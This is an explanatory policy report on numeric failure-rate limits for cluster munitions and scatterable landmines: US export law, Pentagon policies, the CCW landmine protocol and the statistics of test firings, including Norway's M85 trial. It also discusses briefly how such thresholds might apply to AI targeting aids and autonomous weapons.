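# Numeric failure-rate thresholds for weapons, and whether they could govern AI in lethal use

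## What a failure-rate threshold for a weapon says

A failure-rate threshold is a limit on how often a weapon may fail before a rule forbids it. The failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of opportunities to fail. States have agreed on such thresholds for some landmines, and the United States has one for cluster munitions. These are shells, rockets or bombs that open and scatter many smaller explosives, called submunitions or bomblets. Armed forces also use software to find and attack targets, and rules might one day use a similar threshold to determine when they may do so. The munitions rules are a precedent with a record from tests and wars.

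The US rule concerns exports. Since the spending act for 2010, Congress has barred the sale or transfer of cluster munitions unless their bomblets, "after arming, do not result in more than 1 percent unexploded ordnance". The limit applies "across the range of intended operational environments". Congress repeated the wording in its State Department spending bill for fiscal year 2026, and Senator Peter Welch's *Statement on Cluster Munitions* (2026) describes the limit as US law. A separate Pentagon policy governs what American forces may fire.

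### How bomblets and scattered mines work

A cluster munition opens in mid-air and releases from a few dozen to hundreds of bomblets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2024), a briefing for members of Congress. Commanders value it because one round can hit many targets spread over an area. Many bomblets have a simple mechanical fuze. The bomblet's spin arms the fuze, and the bomblet then explodes on impact or after a delay, according to the 2019 edition of *Cluster Munitions*.

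That sequence can fail if the bomblet lands in mud, catches in a tree, or strikes the ground at an angle that does not set off the fuze. Age, air temperature, the method of delivery and damage after release also affect whether it explodes. A bomblet that does not explode as intended and remains on or in the ground is a dud. Some designs add a self-destruct mechanism, a second fuze meant to explode the bomblet if the first does not. These mechanisms reduce the number of duds but do not eliminate them.

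A scatterable landmine also arrives by aircraft, artillery or missile, but it is designed to lie live until a person or vehicle sets it off, and it can stay live after the fighting has moved on. States addressed this problem in 1996 in Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty whose parties adopt new rules by consensus. According to *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), mines delivered from a distance must have both a self-destruct mechanism and self-deactivation. Self-deactivation is a backup for mines that fail to blow themselves up, in which a part the mine needs to work, such as a battery, irreversibly runs down.

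Duds harm civilians because they outlast the battle, and Human Rights Watch's *US Embraces Cluster Munitions* (2017) compares them to landmines for that reason. The International Committee of the Red Cross estimates that 9 million to 27 million unexploded bomblets remained in Laos after the American bombing of the 1960s and 1970s, with more than 10,000 civilian casualties since. Bomblets are small and people pick them up. One type that US aircraft dropped on Afghanistan had the same color and size as the food aid packets dropped there. Children made up nearly half of the people whom leftover bomblets killed or maimed in one annual survey that Common Dreams reported. Dominican Republic Post's *Cluster munitions kill, wound over 1,000 globally in 2025* (2026) reports that cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people that year, a total that is not limited to duds.

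### Six things a threshold has to fix

A one percent failure threshold means little until someone has specified which events count as failures, what to divide the failures by, the operating conditions, the confidence level, who checks, and what happens if the weapon exceeds the threshold. Congress specified some of these in the export rule and left others open.

A threshold first has to define which event counts as a failure. The export rule counts "unexploded ordnance". DVIDS's *New Cluster Bomb Policy Aims to Reduce Collateral Damage*, a US military news item on the Pentagon's 2008 policy, instead says that 99 percent of bomblets must explode on contact. A bomblet that fails on landing but blows up a minute later, when its self-destruct mechanism fires, meets the export rule but not the version in the news item. The words "after arming" are also ambiguous, because they can be read as leaving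 out bomblets whose fuzes never armed. The share of bomblets left both unexploded and armed is called the dangerous dud rate, and it can be much lower than the plain dud rate. If a tester fires 1,000 bomblets and finds 30 unexploded, 8 of them armed, the dud rate is 3 percent and the dangerous dud rate is 0.8 percent. The weapon would then meet a 1 percent limit only if the limit applied to dangerous duds, though a farmer who finds one of the 30 will seldom know whether it is armed.

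The US rule measures failures per bomblet, which is a generous choice. NATO dropped 1,765 cluster bombs containing about 295,000 bomblets in the 1999 Kosovo war, or roughly 167 in each. If each bomblet had a 1 percent chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that a given bomb left no duds would be 0.99 to the power of 167, or about 19 percent. The failure rate per bomb would therefore be about 81 percent, if leaving any dud counts as failure. A percentage also doesn't limit the total number of duds. American and British forces used an estimated 1.8 million to 2 million bomblets in the first three weeks of the 2003 Iraq war. A 1 percent limit would have allowed 18,000 to 20,000 duds.

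Operating conditions are the terrain, weather, enemy behavior, users and settings for which someone claims a failure rate. Congress wrote "across the range of intended operational environments", which doesn't specify which environments are intended, or whether the limit applies to the average over all of them or to each one. If a type of bomblet fails 0.5 percent of the time on hard ground and 4 percent of the time in mud, and nine in ten land on hard ground, the average failure rate is 0.85 percent. The bomblet would meet a 1 percent limit on the average, but people living near the mud would face a rate four times that limit.

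The article *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* goes further and denies that a weapon has a single reliability score. A rifle, for example, jams more often in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest, and less often when the marine using it keeps the sand out. One should therefore ask whether a system is reliable for a given task when a given person uses it. This argument seems right, but it only rules out a failure rate stated without conditions. A threshold could still specify the conditions, though the list would be long and would have to include the training of the people who use the weapon.

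Testers can't fire every bomblet to find the true dud rate, so they fire a sample, whose dud rate may differ from the true one. If a type has a true dud rate of 2 percent, a trial of 100 bomblets will still produce no duds about 13 percent of the time. A test's confidence level describes how rarely it would pass a system whose true failure rate is above the threshold; at 95 percent confidence, that would happen at most one time in twenty. The export rule doesn't specify a confidence level. Sparrow, Tretiak and colleagues (2014), in *Testing to Ensure Compliance with 1% Unexploded Ordnance (UXO) Limitations*, report that Pentagon guidance calls for testing that can determine compliance "with reasonable confidence", which could mean a cheap trial or a very expensive one.

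The clearest statement of who checks a weapon's failure rate concerns the Pentagon's 2008 policy for its own forces, which set a 1 percent limit to apply after 2018. In a July 2008 State Department cable, reproduced in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2008), officials told the British and Australian governments that each armed service would verify the failure rate of its own bomblets, and they mentioned no outside inspector. The services were to check before and after combat use, and to "take remedial action" if the rate was too high.

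The two US rules differ in what happens when a weapon breaches the limit. Under the export rule, a type that does not meet the limit may not leave the country, except for disposal. This sanction is clear, but it applies before anyone uses the weapon, and the rule has no procedure for a type that passes its trials and then performs badly in war. The policy on American use had a firm deadline until 2017, when the Pentagon dropped the deadline and let senior commanders approve bomblets above the limit in extreme situations.

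### Doing nothing, acting at the wrong time, hitting the wrong target

A weapon can fail by doing nothing, as when a bomblet hits the ground and doesn't explode. It can act at the wrong time, as when a mine that should have destroyed itself kills someone months later. It can also attack the wrong target. The 1 percent rule and the landmine protocol's self-destruction requirements cover only the first two kinds of failure, so they don't count a bomblet that explodes on time in a schoolyard as a failure.

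Congress's export rule, the best-known numeric limit on a weapon, also has a condition about the choice of target. The buyer must agree to use the weapons only against clearly defined military targets, and not where civilians are known to be present or normally live. Unlike the condition for the fuze, this one is a promise about conduct and sets no percentage.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. An AI targeting aid proposes or ranks targets for a person to approve. Either can malfunction like other equipment, but critics mainly fear that it will choose the wrong target by mistaking a civilian for a fighter or failing to recognize that a soldier is surrendering.

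Wrong-target failures are harder to define than duds. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* describes the anti-radiation missile, which locks onto the strongest radio source within its field of search and destroys it. Such missiles generally cannot distinguish a civilian transmitter from a military radar, so one that hits a civilian transmitter has not malfunctioned. The article blames the people who fired it into an area where it did not belong, and still counts the missile as reliable. This assigns blame fairly, but if a threshold excluded every error traceable to bad deployment, the recorded failure rate could be very low while civilians died. The line between malfunction and misuse is also less clear for systems that learn from data, because their designers cannot list in advance everything the system will mistake for a target. The article argues that opaque systems can still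 be reliable, since armies rely on combat dogs, which are also opaque. That may be true, but the evidence of reliability would then have to come from a track record in similar conditions, which a new system does not yet have.

The error rate also depends on what the errors are divided by. Suppose a targeting aid examines 10,000 vehicles and proposes 100 as targets, of which 10 are civilian. Its error rate is 0.1 percent of the vehicles examined but 10 percent of the proposals, so a 1 percent limit would permit the system by the first measure and forbid it by the second. If a human reviewer then rejects 5 of the 10 bad proposals, the resulting rate describes the software and the reviewer together. Operating conditions also differ because, unlike mud around a fuze, an enemy can adapt to the software by learning what it looks for, then disguising a military truck or moving it next to a clinic.

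### What the law of war already requires

Any threshold would apply in addition to the law of war. The main text is Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has signed but not ratified. Its rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objects, and protects fighters who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Article 51(4) prohibits indiscriminate attacks, which include those using a weapon that "cannot be directed at a specific military objective" or whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker should expect civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule on precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, to choose means that limit civilian harm, and to call off an attack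 once it becomes clear that the target is not military. Under Article 36, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

None of these rules contains a number, and it is hard to see how the proportionality rule could. A missile that goes astray one time in fifty may be lawful to fire at a warship on the open sea but unlawful to fire into a market town, where a stray missile is far more likely to kill civilians. A low error rate also would not release a commander from the duty to verify the target. A threshold could therefore be at most one condition among several.

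A rate still enters the legal analysis through Article 36. A reviewer deciding whether a weapon *can* be directed at a military objective has to judge how often it would miss, and if it would miss too often, the reviewer must conclude that it can't. The protocol leaves each state to decide how often is too often, and the main argument for a threshold is that it would put that limit in writing.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

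Treaties, statutes and official cables give the exact wording of what governments agreed to or ordered. The 2008 cable is good evidence that the American services were supposed to check their bomblets after combat, but it is no evidence that they did.

Measuring a weapon's performance requires trials or field counts. Testers know how many bomblets they fired, so they can calculate a failure rate, but only for the ground, weather and handling they chose. People who clear land after a war see how the weapon performed where civilians live, but they often have to estimate how many bomblets fell there. The two sources give very different rates. The Congressional Research Service reports that some manufacturers claim failure rates of 2 to 5 percent, while clearance specialists have frequently reported 10 to 30 percent. Norwegian People's Aid, which works on mine clearance, also finds a substantial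 difference between rates in testing and rates in combat. Harsher conditions could explain much of that gap, and uncertain counting some of it.

Wartime reports from journalists, officials or campaigners can establish that an error happened and sometimes how, but they seldom include the total number of uses needed to calculate a failure rate. The 1,063 casualties of 2025 measure harm, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from them without knowing how many bomblets the armies used and how many of the victims were hit by duds. Reports about AI targeting have the same gap when they describe a mistaken strike without giving the number of strikes.

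Legal and ethical arguments are useful for deciding which errors should count, who should be held responsible for them, and whether meeting a failure-rate threshold is enough to make a weapon acceptable to use. They don't provide the failure rates themselves.

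## Thresholds written into the landmine protocol and US rules

More than 100 states have accepted numeric limits on how often a landmine may stay live. The limits are in the Technical Annex to Amended Protocol II (*Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps*, 1996). The parties include the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel, according to the treaty's entry in Verdragenbank, a Dutch government database. None of these six signed the 2008 treaty that bans cluster munitions.

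In 2001, the Pentagon set a US limit on bomblet failure rates as a goal for its own purchases. Later administrations set a deadline for meeting it, dropped the deadline, and bypassed the law that set the same limit for exports in order to arm Ukraine.

### Two limits for scattered mines

The annex allows no more than 10 percent of activated scatterable anti-personnel mines to fail to self-destruct within 30 days of landing. Each mine must also have a back-up self-deactivation mechanism. With both mechanisms together, no more than one activated mine in a thousand may still function as a mine after 120 days.

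These two limits imply a third, for the back-up. If 1,000 mines are activated and the self-destruct mechanism only just meets its limit, 100 mines are left after 30 days. Assuming none of those explodes late, the back-up must disable at least 99 of them by day 120, so it may fail in at most 1 percent. If the self-destruct mechanism is better and fails in only 2 percent of mines, the back-up may fail in up to 5 percent of the remaining 20.

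If the two mechanisms fail independently, a designer can test the back-up by itself, on any mines, and require it to fail in no more than 1 percent of them. But a manufacturing fault could affect both mechanisms. In the worst case, every mine whose back-up fails also has a failed self-destruct mechanism. A back-up that fails in 1 percent of all mines would then leave 10 mines in 1,000 still working after 120 days, ten times the limit.

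One in a thousand is much stricter than the 1 percent that Congress applies to bomblets, but it covers a narrower kind of failure. A mine with a dead battery no longer functions as a mine, so it meets the limit even though its explosive is still in the ground. The 120-day limit is therefore closer to a limit on dangerous duds than to a limit on all duds. It is also easier to meet than it looks, because a battery runs down by itself, while self-destruction needs a fuze and a charge to work weeks after a rough landing. That difference may be why the 120-day limit is so much lower than the limit for self-destruction, though the protocol's text includes no reason for any of its four figures.

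The limits also do not apply to all mines. Hand-laid anti-personnel mines have to meet them only outside areas that troops mark, fence and monitor. Inside such an area, an army may use unreliable mines and keep them live indefinitely, provided that its troops clear them before leaving or hand the area to another state's forces, who then take over the duty. Scattered anti-vehicle mines have no numeric limit. They need an effective mechanism and a back-up only "to the extent feasible", and should stop working once they no longer serve their military purpose.

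### A duty to design well, without inspection

The annex requires states to design and construct mines to meet the limits, but it doesn't specify a test, a confidence level, or the soil and temperatures in which the limits apply. If 5 percent of a type of mine failed to self-destruct in trials and 15 percent failed in a winter war, the state that laid them could argue that it had complied because it had designed them to the standard. The US export law leaves less room for this argument because it limits the outcome, requiring that bomblets "do not result in" more than 1 percent unexploded ordnance.

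States could also postpone compliance for mines they had already made. A state that declared on joining that it couldn't comply immediately had up to nine years from the protocol's entry into force in December 1998. In the meantime, it had to use noncompliant mines as little as feasible, and its scattered mines still had to meet either the self-destruction or the self-deactivation requirement. China deferred the limits for both scattered and hand-laid mines, and Belarus deferred them for hand-laid mines. Hungary declined the deferral and said it would destroy its whole stock of anti-personnel mines by the end of 2000.

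Article 13 provides for an annual conference and for annual reports "on any of the following matters", which include the steps a state has taken to meet the technical requirements, so a state could apparently report on training and mine clearance and leave out its mines' reliability. Article 14 obliges each state to prevent and punish violations by its own people and to consult the other parties about problems. Neither article lets an outside body inspect a factory, watch a test firing or demand test data.

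The protocol requires forces that scatter mines to record how many they laid, which is one of the two numbers needed to check a failure rate. They must also record the type of mine, where and when the mines were laid, and when they should self-destruct. After the fighting, they must normally give these records to the other side and to the UN Secretary-General, although a state may withhold them while enemy forces remain on its territory. A clearance team with the records could divide the number of live mines it found by the number laid. Teams clearing bomblets often have to estimate how many were used. However, the protocol doesn't require anyone to do the calculation or to report a bad result.

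### The Pentagon's goal of 2001

Defense Secretary William Cohen set the first US figure in a memo of January 10, 2001, after unexploded bomblets had caused concern in the Gulf War and Kosovo. The memo is reprinted in *Munitions System Reliability* (2005), a report by the Defense Science Board, a panel of Pentagon advisers. Cohen stated the figure as a goal, writing that the department's "desire" was to field future bomblets that functioned at least 99 percent of the time. He added that the rate might be lower in operations because of terrain and weather.

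The memo applied only to bomblet types that reached full-rate production in fiscal year 2005 or later. The services could keep older bomblets until they used or replaced them, and a council of senior officers could waive the policy for large programs. Cohen also told program managers to weigh the cost of a higher functioning rate against the benefit of fewer duds. Pentagon acquisition officials were to judge compliance.

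Descriptions of the policy became firmer over time. In an October 2004 report to Congress, the Pentagon wrote that future bomblets "must comply with the desired goal" or receive a waiver. The 2018 edition of Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States Cluster Munition Ban Policy*, a country profile by a research group that campaigns for a ban, describes the memo as requiring all bomblets produced since 2005 to fail less than 1 percent of the time. The policy worked that way for some purchases, but the memo's wording is weaker.

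The exemption for older weapons covered nearly the whole arsenal. Human Rights Watch's *Time to Take Stock* (2005) found that only 30,990 of the roughly 728 million bomblets in the Pentagon's stock count, about 0.004 percent, had self-destruct mechanisms. Even at the Pentagon's own failure rates, firing the entire stock would have left more than 27 million duds. Defense Science Board members estimated that refitting the old munitions could easily cost billions of dollars, and warned that changing weapons never designed for upgrades might introduce new faults.

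The threshold changed what the Army bought, but the weapons it would have fired in a war stayed largely the same. The Army could no longer buy a helicopter rocket whose bomblets had a 6 percent dud rate. In December 2008 it also decided to stop buying a bomblet warhead for its guided rockets because up to 5 percent of the bomblets failed, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### Where the 1 percent came from

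In April 2001, Melita, the Pentagon's deputy director for munitions, briefly explained the 99 percent reliability rate in *A Viewpoint from OSD*, a set of slides for a fuze industry conference (Melita, 2001). He said the technology for 100 percent was not yet available. He listed the policy's benefits as greater combat effectiveness and more safety for American troops, peacekeepers and civilians. He also called the funding trends for fuzes "bleak" and expected the policy to help.

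This explains why the Pentagon didn't demand perfection, but not why it chose 99 percent over 98 or 99.5. One possible answer is suggested by the Defense Science Board's remark that conventional munitions are typically 95 to 99 percent reliable. Cohen's goal was at the top of that range, so he was asking designers of future bomblets to match the best reliability the Pentagon typically got from its other munitions.

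Richard Moyes, a researcher at the campaign group Landmine Action, suspected that 1 percent was the lowest failure rate that munitions could reach in tests. Some evidence fits this. Moyes edited a study of the M85, a bomblet with a self-destruct mechanism that many states considered the most reliable available. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) reported that most references credited the bomblet with a failure rate below 1 percent, and that several manufacturers claimed rates below 1 or 2 percent for similar designs. Mark Hiznay of Human Rights Watch said in Common Dreams' *Cluster Bomb Treaty's Moral Force May Deter US* (2008) that a 1 percent rate might be possible "in perfect laboratory conditions" but not in the field.

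Other evidence fits Moyes's suspicion less well. The American bomblets that Melita listed as subject to the new policy included types to which the Pentagon later assigned dud rates of 4 to 6 percent, and he acknowledged in his slides that problems in design and manufacturing remained unsolved. So most American producers had not reached the 1 percent target in 2001. Moyes's suspicion is plausible if it refers to the best designs, but it is unconfirmed. Neither Cohen's memo nor Melita's slides contain a calculation that leads to 1 percent.

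Neither document derives the figure from harm to civilians. That would mean starting with the number of duds that people in an area could tolerate, then using the number of bomblets an army expects to fire there to calculate a permitted failure rate. The board's advisers instead started with failure rates and calculated the number of duds. One rocket launcher can fire 12 rockets, each with 644 bomblets, in less than a minute. At a 1 percent failure rate, that volley leaves 77 duds. The advisers thought 5 percent more probable. At that rate, six launchers firing two volleys each would leave more than 4,600 duds over three square kilometers, and a clearance unit of 300 people would need about five years to remove them. A limit based on harm would have to restrict the number of bomblets fired as well as the share that fail.

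### The 2008 deadline and the export law

Defense Secretary Robert Gates replaced Cohen's goal with a rule about use. His June 2008 policy required cluster munitions that American forces used after 2018 to leave less than 1 percent of their bomblets unexploded, with no waivers. Until that requirement took effect, senior regional commanders had to approve any use of munitions above the limit. The ten-year delay gave the services time to develop and buy replacements, according to the U.S. State Department's *Q&A on New DoD Cluster Munitions Policy* (2008), a cable answering British and Australian questions.

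The Pentagon also had a diplomatic reason for the policy. States had agreed on the text of the cluster munitions ban in May 2008, and the Pentagon presented its own rule as a "viable alternative", according to the DVIDS account of the announcement. It planned to use the policy in the separate CCW talks then under way. A Pentagon spokeswoman argued that a ban would leave a critical gap in American capabilities, and that if an enemy put a military target on the roof of an occupied building, cluster bombs would kill fewer civilians than larger weapons would.

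Gates's policy required each service to check its failure rates after combat, but it isn't clear that the services could have done so. Three years earlier, the Defense Science Board had found no systematic method for determining how often American munitions failed in combat. The board called the available data inconsistent and largely anecdotal. It recommended a database of the type, number and location of munitions fired, which would have provided a reliable total for calculating failure rates.

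Congress was already applying the same 1 percent limit to exports. The cable cites it in the foreign operations spending law for fiscal year 2008, before the 2010 act whose wording later laws repeated. The limit complicated another part of the new policy. According to *Cluster Bomb Treaty's Moral Force May Deter U.S* (Cassanos, 2008), the United States planned to reduce its non-compliant stocks before 2018 by exporting them. The cable, however, assured allies that all existing restrictions on transfers would still apply, and added that buyers would have to promise not to use such weapons after 2018.

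The Pentagon agency that handles arms sales concluded in 2011 that only one American cluster munition, the Sensor Fuzed Weapon, met the export limit. Its guided version, the CBU-105, drops ten bomblets, each carrying four small warheads that use infrared sensors to find vehicles and can destroy themselves if they find none. The agency's 2016 guidance referred to bomblets with a "Confirmed 99% or Higher Tested Rate", which suggests that officials treated Congress's phrase about "intended operational environments" as something to settle by testing.

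The United States agreed to sell the weapon to seven buyers, including India, South Korea and Saudi Arabia. A Saudi-led coalition used it in Yemen in 2015 and 2016, where Human Rights Watch found warheads that had failed in at least three attacks and judged that the weapon's failure rate exceeded the 1 percent limit. In May 2016 the Obama administration suspended cluster munition transfers to Saudi Arabia after reports of use in civilian areas, which concerned the buyer's promise about targets rather than the failure rate. That promise was incomplete because the sales agreement left out Congress's ban on using the weapons "in areas normally inhabited by civilians", according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor. The manufacturer, Textron, announced the end of production that August.

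### The 2017 policy and the Ukraine waiver

The Sensor Fuzed Weapon was also the only American cluster munition that the Pentagon considered compliant with Gates's rule, so meeting the 2018 deadline would have required giving up more than 99.9 percent of the stock. Deputy Secretary of Defense Patrick Shanahan withdrew the deadline on November 30, 2017, thirteen months before it was due to take effect.

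Shanahan cited new enemy capabilities and several years of underinvestment in replacements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Reversing Course, DoD Will Retain Cluster Munitions* quotes him as writing that the United States must not lose its "competitive advantage". His policy sets no new deadline. Commanders may approve munitions above the 1 percent threshold to meet immediate wartime needs, and may accept such munitions from other countries. The services will keep existing stocks until they have enough replacements.

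New purchases still have to meet a standard, but Shanahan gave the services three ways to do it, and a munition needs to satisfy only one:

- No more than 1 percent of the bomblets fail to detonate "once properly dispensed" from their container.
- Each bomblet has four design features. It needs internal power to arm and explode, has an electronic self-destruct mechanism, and becomes inoperable within 15 minutes if it arms but fails to explode. If it never arms, handling it can't arm or detonate it later.
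- The 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions doesn't prohibit the munition.

The first option keeps the old figure but excludes containers that fail to open properly and any bomblets left unexploded as a result. The second sets no failure rate, so a bomblet that fails 5 percent of the time could qualify if its duds lose power quickly enough. Shanahan's memo follows the landmine protocol almost word for word on this option, since both describe "the irreversible exhaustion of a component" that the weapon needs to operate. The third option uses a treaty the United States rejected as a purchasing standard. Under it, the Army bought 3,676 Swedish shells, each with two target-seeking bomblets, in 2019–2021 for $209 million.

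Supporters saw the change as modest. Ryan Boone, an analyst quoted in the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments' *Pentagon Eases Restrictions on Cluster Munitions*, argued that the new policy mostly kept to the 2008 memo and avoided a "self-imposed capability gap" while the services developed replacements. Senator Patrick Leahy objected that the Pentagon could not be relied on to keep its commitment. Boone's description is fair for new purchases, where the 1 percent threshold remained one option. For use in war, however, the 2008 policy's main provision was a limit that nobody could waive, and Shanahan removed it.

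In July 2023, President Joe Biden approved the transfer of artillery-fired cluster munitions to Ukraine despite the export limit. Officials put their dud rate below 2.35 percent, so even the government's own figure was more than twice the legal limit of 1 percent. The 2023 edition of Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States Cluster Munition Ban Policy* reports that Congress had not included a waiver in the rule. A White House official instead cited the Foreign Assistance Act, which lets a president provide aid despite export restrictions after determining that the aid is vital to American security and notifying Congress. Six days after the announcement, the House of Representatives rejected a proposal to block the transfer by 276 votes to 147.

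The people who could make exceptions had an immediate military reason to do so. Senior officers could waive Cohen's policy, commanders can approve munitions above Shanahan's limit, and Biden bypassed the export law to supply an ally at war. A similar threshold for another weapon would have the same weakness unless someone without responsibility for winning the war had to agree to each exception.

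These official papers record what was decided, but they give conflicting failure rates for the weapons. An Army study of July 2000 gave a 14 percent failure rate for the bomblets in two types of American artillery shell. The Pentagon's 2004 report to Congress gave 3 percent for the same bomblets, and Human Rights Watch could find no reason for the difference. The shells sent to Ukraine under the 2.35 percent claim appear to be the same two types, and the Pentagon has classified the test data behind that claim.

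The Biden administration had not announced a review of the 2017 policy by July 2023. Congress has kept the export limit. The Army has budgeted nearly $500 million for 2022–2028 to replace its old cluster shells. One replacement, the Israeli-designed XM1208, releases nine bomblets instead of the 72 or 88 in the shells it would replace. Another, the XM1180, is a guided anti-armor shell that apparently carries a single warhead. The Army planned to decide in 2026 whether to formally adopt the XM1180 and in 2028 whether to begin full production. Since 2015, the Army has also been buying a rocket warhead that scatters 160,000 tungsten fragments and contains no bomblets, so a bomblet failure rate does not apply to it.

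## Test firings, and how many tests a threshold needs

Test firings can show whether the Army's new shells meet a 1 percent limit. Anyone planning a test has to decide how many bomblets to fire, and that number rises quickly as the limit gets stricter.

### From a limit to a number of bomblets

If each bomblet fails independently with probability p, the chance that n bomblets all explode is (1 − p)^n. At a failure rate of 1 percent, the chance that 299 bomblets all explode is just below 5 percent, so a tester who fires 299 and finds no duds can claim a rate under 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. For other limits, the number of tests needed is about 3 divided by the limit. The landmine protocol allows at most 0.1 percent of mines to still work after 120 days. Showing that a type of mine meets this limit, with the same confidence, would take a test of 2,995 mines in which none still worked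 after that time.

A larger trial can allow for some duds. With 473 bomblets and a true rate of 1 percent, the chance of no duds is 0.9 percent and the chance of exactly one is 4.1 percent. Together these come to just under 5 percent, so 473 bomblets with one dud support the same claim as 299 with none. King and colleagues used this method in their study of the M85, the Israeli-designed bomblet with a self-destruct mechanism. They calculated how many bomblets a tester must fire to show, at 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below a given limit:

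| Limit | No duds | 1 dud | 2 duds | 3 duds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 99 | 157 | 208 | 257 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 | 386 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 773 |
| 0.3% | 998 | 1,580 | 2,097 | 2,583 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 | 7,752 |
| 0.06% | 4,992 | 7,905 | 10,491 | 12,921 |

The tester has to choose a column of the table before firing. King and colleagues suggest that a team that finds duds can keep firing until it reaches the larger number, but this gives a bad type of bomblet several chances to pass. If a team stops at 299 firings after no duds, but continues to 473 after one and to 628 after two, a type with a true failure rate of exactly 1 percent will pass about 9 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. A team that wants the option to keep firing needs larger numbers than those in the table.

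Small trials also often reject weapons that meet the limit. A type with a true failure rate of 0.7 percent complies with a 1 percent limit, but would get through 299 firings without a dud only 12 percent of the time. Even a type that fails once in a thousand firings would be rejected in about one trial in four. Larger trials reduce this problem. In a trial of 1,000 bomblets, a tester can accept at most 4 duds, or 0.4 percent, and still claim a rate under 1 percent. In a trial of 10,000, the maximum is 83, and the type with the 0.7 percent rate would pass about 94 percent of the time. A manufacturer whose bomblet is only slightly better than the limit therefore has to pay for a very large trial.

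The cost of a test depends on how many bomblets each shell or rocket carries. The Army's Swedish shells hold two bomblets and cost about $57,000 each, so firing 299 bomblets would take 150 shells and about $8.5 million in ammunition. Older weapons look much cheaper to test, since one rocket with 644 bomblets supplies more than twice the number required.

### Bomblets from the same shell

A single rocket would still be a poor trial, because the table assumes that bomblets fail independently. Bomblets from one shell share a propellant charge, a rate of spin and a time fuze. The gun crew should set the fuze to open the shell 400 to 600 meters above the ground. If the shell opens too low, many of its bomblets may hit the ground before they can arm.

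Suppose one shell in ten opens too low and half of its bomblets fail, while every other bomblet works. The failure rate is then 5 percent. If each shell holds 49 bomblets, as the M85's usually does, seven shells are enough for the 299 needed for a 1 percent limit. There is a 48 percent chance that none of the seven opens too low. A bomblet with five times the permitted failure rate would therefore pass almost half the time, although the test in the table is supposed to pass a type just at the limit at most one time in twenty.

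Statisticians describe this dependence with a correlation r, which is 0 if bomblets in a shell fail independently and 1 if they all fail or all work together. With m bomblets in each shell, a sample of n bomblets gives about as much information on the failure rate as n / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. For 49 bomblets to a shell and a correlation of 0.05, the divisor is 1 + 48 × 0.05, or 3.4, so a trial of 9,408 bomblets would give as much information as about 2,800 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.01 the equivalent would be about 6,400, and at a correlation of 1 it would be 192, the number of shells.

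The value of 0.05 is an assumption. Norway fired 9,408 M85 bomblets in 2006, but King and colleagues published the dud counts by propellant charge, not by shell, so readers can't calculate the correlation. Requiring testers to publish dud counts for each shell would fix this with almost no extra work.

The problem is smaller for designs with fewer bomblets. The Army's XM1208 has nine to a shell, so at the same correlation the divisor would be only 1.4. But the Army would have to fire 34 shells to test 299 bomblets.

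### Norway's trial of the M85

Norway bought the M85 after producers presented test results with failure rates as low as 1 percent, according to Norwegian People's Aid. In July 2004 the government told a meeting of the CCW states that it had set a national failure-rate limit of 1 percent for bomblets. It said the limit would apply "regardless actual climatic conditions and regardless the terrain in the target area". Norway believed at the time that its own stock of cluster shells, which made up 40 percent of its artillery ammunition, met the limit.

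Two test results then leaked to the press. British M85s had failed at a rate of 2.3 percent in a trial on a Norwegian range in autumn 2005, and Norway's own stock had failed at a rate of 2.04 percent in another test. The defense minister ordered new tests, which took place over three weeks in September and October 2006.

A howitzer fired 192 shells containing 9,408 bomblets at Hjerkinn, a firing range in the mountains of central Norway, from distances of 17 and 21 kilometers. Acoustic and optical sensors recorded the time and position of each explosion. The timing let the testers distinguish bomblets that exploded on impact from those that self-destructed afterward. Bomb disposal teams then searched the field and found 104 duds, or 1.11 percent of the bomblets.

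The table below adds a 95 percent interval to each result, calculated as if each bomblet failed or worked independently of the others. The interval is the range of true failure rates that fit the result reasonably well.

| Propellant charge | Shells | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower (636 m/s) | 128 | 6,272 | 58 | 0.92% | 0.7–1.2% |
| Higher (791 m/s) | 64 | 3,136 | 46 | 1.47% | 1.1–2.0% |
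| Both | 192 | 9,408 | 104 | 1.11% | 0.9–1.3% |

The overall result doesn't settle whether the M85 met a 1 percent limit on that field, since it is consistent with a true rate of either 0.95 or 1.25 percent. The result for the higher charge rules out a rate under 1 percent. The observed rate for the lower charge was below the limit, but its interval extends above 1 percent, so Norway had not shown compliance at that charge either.

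Correlation makes these results less certain. If it was 0.05, the overall interval widens to roughly 0.8 to 1.6 percent, and the interval for the higher charge to about 0.8 to 2.5 percent. Even a correlation of 0.02 would widen the higher-charge interval enough to include 1 percent. So the most comprehensive cluster munition trial Norway had ever carried out may have been too small to show that the M85 broke a 1 percent limit, even at the charge where it did worst.

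The decision after an uncertain result depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the manufacturer must prove that its bomblet complies, the M85 clearly failed, because a trial of this size allows only about 78 duds at 95 percent confidence. If a critic must prove that the bomblet breaks the limit, the overall result was not enough to prove it, and the M85 could have stayed in service. Norway had set a limit without choosing between these rules, but it treated the result as a failure and extended the moratorium already in place on its cluster munitions.

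### How test design moved the figure

King and colleagues call the data collection at Hjerkinn possibly among the most accurate anywhere. But the 1.11 percent figure also depended on choices about what to fire, how hard to fire it and what kind of ground to fire at.

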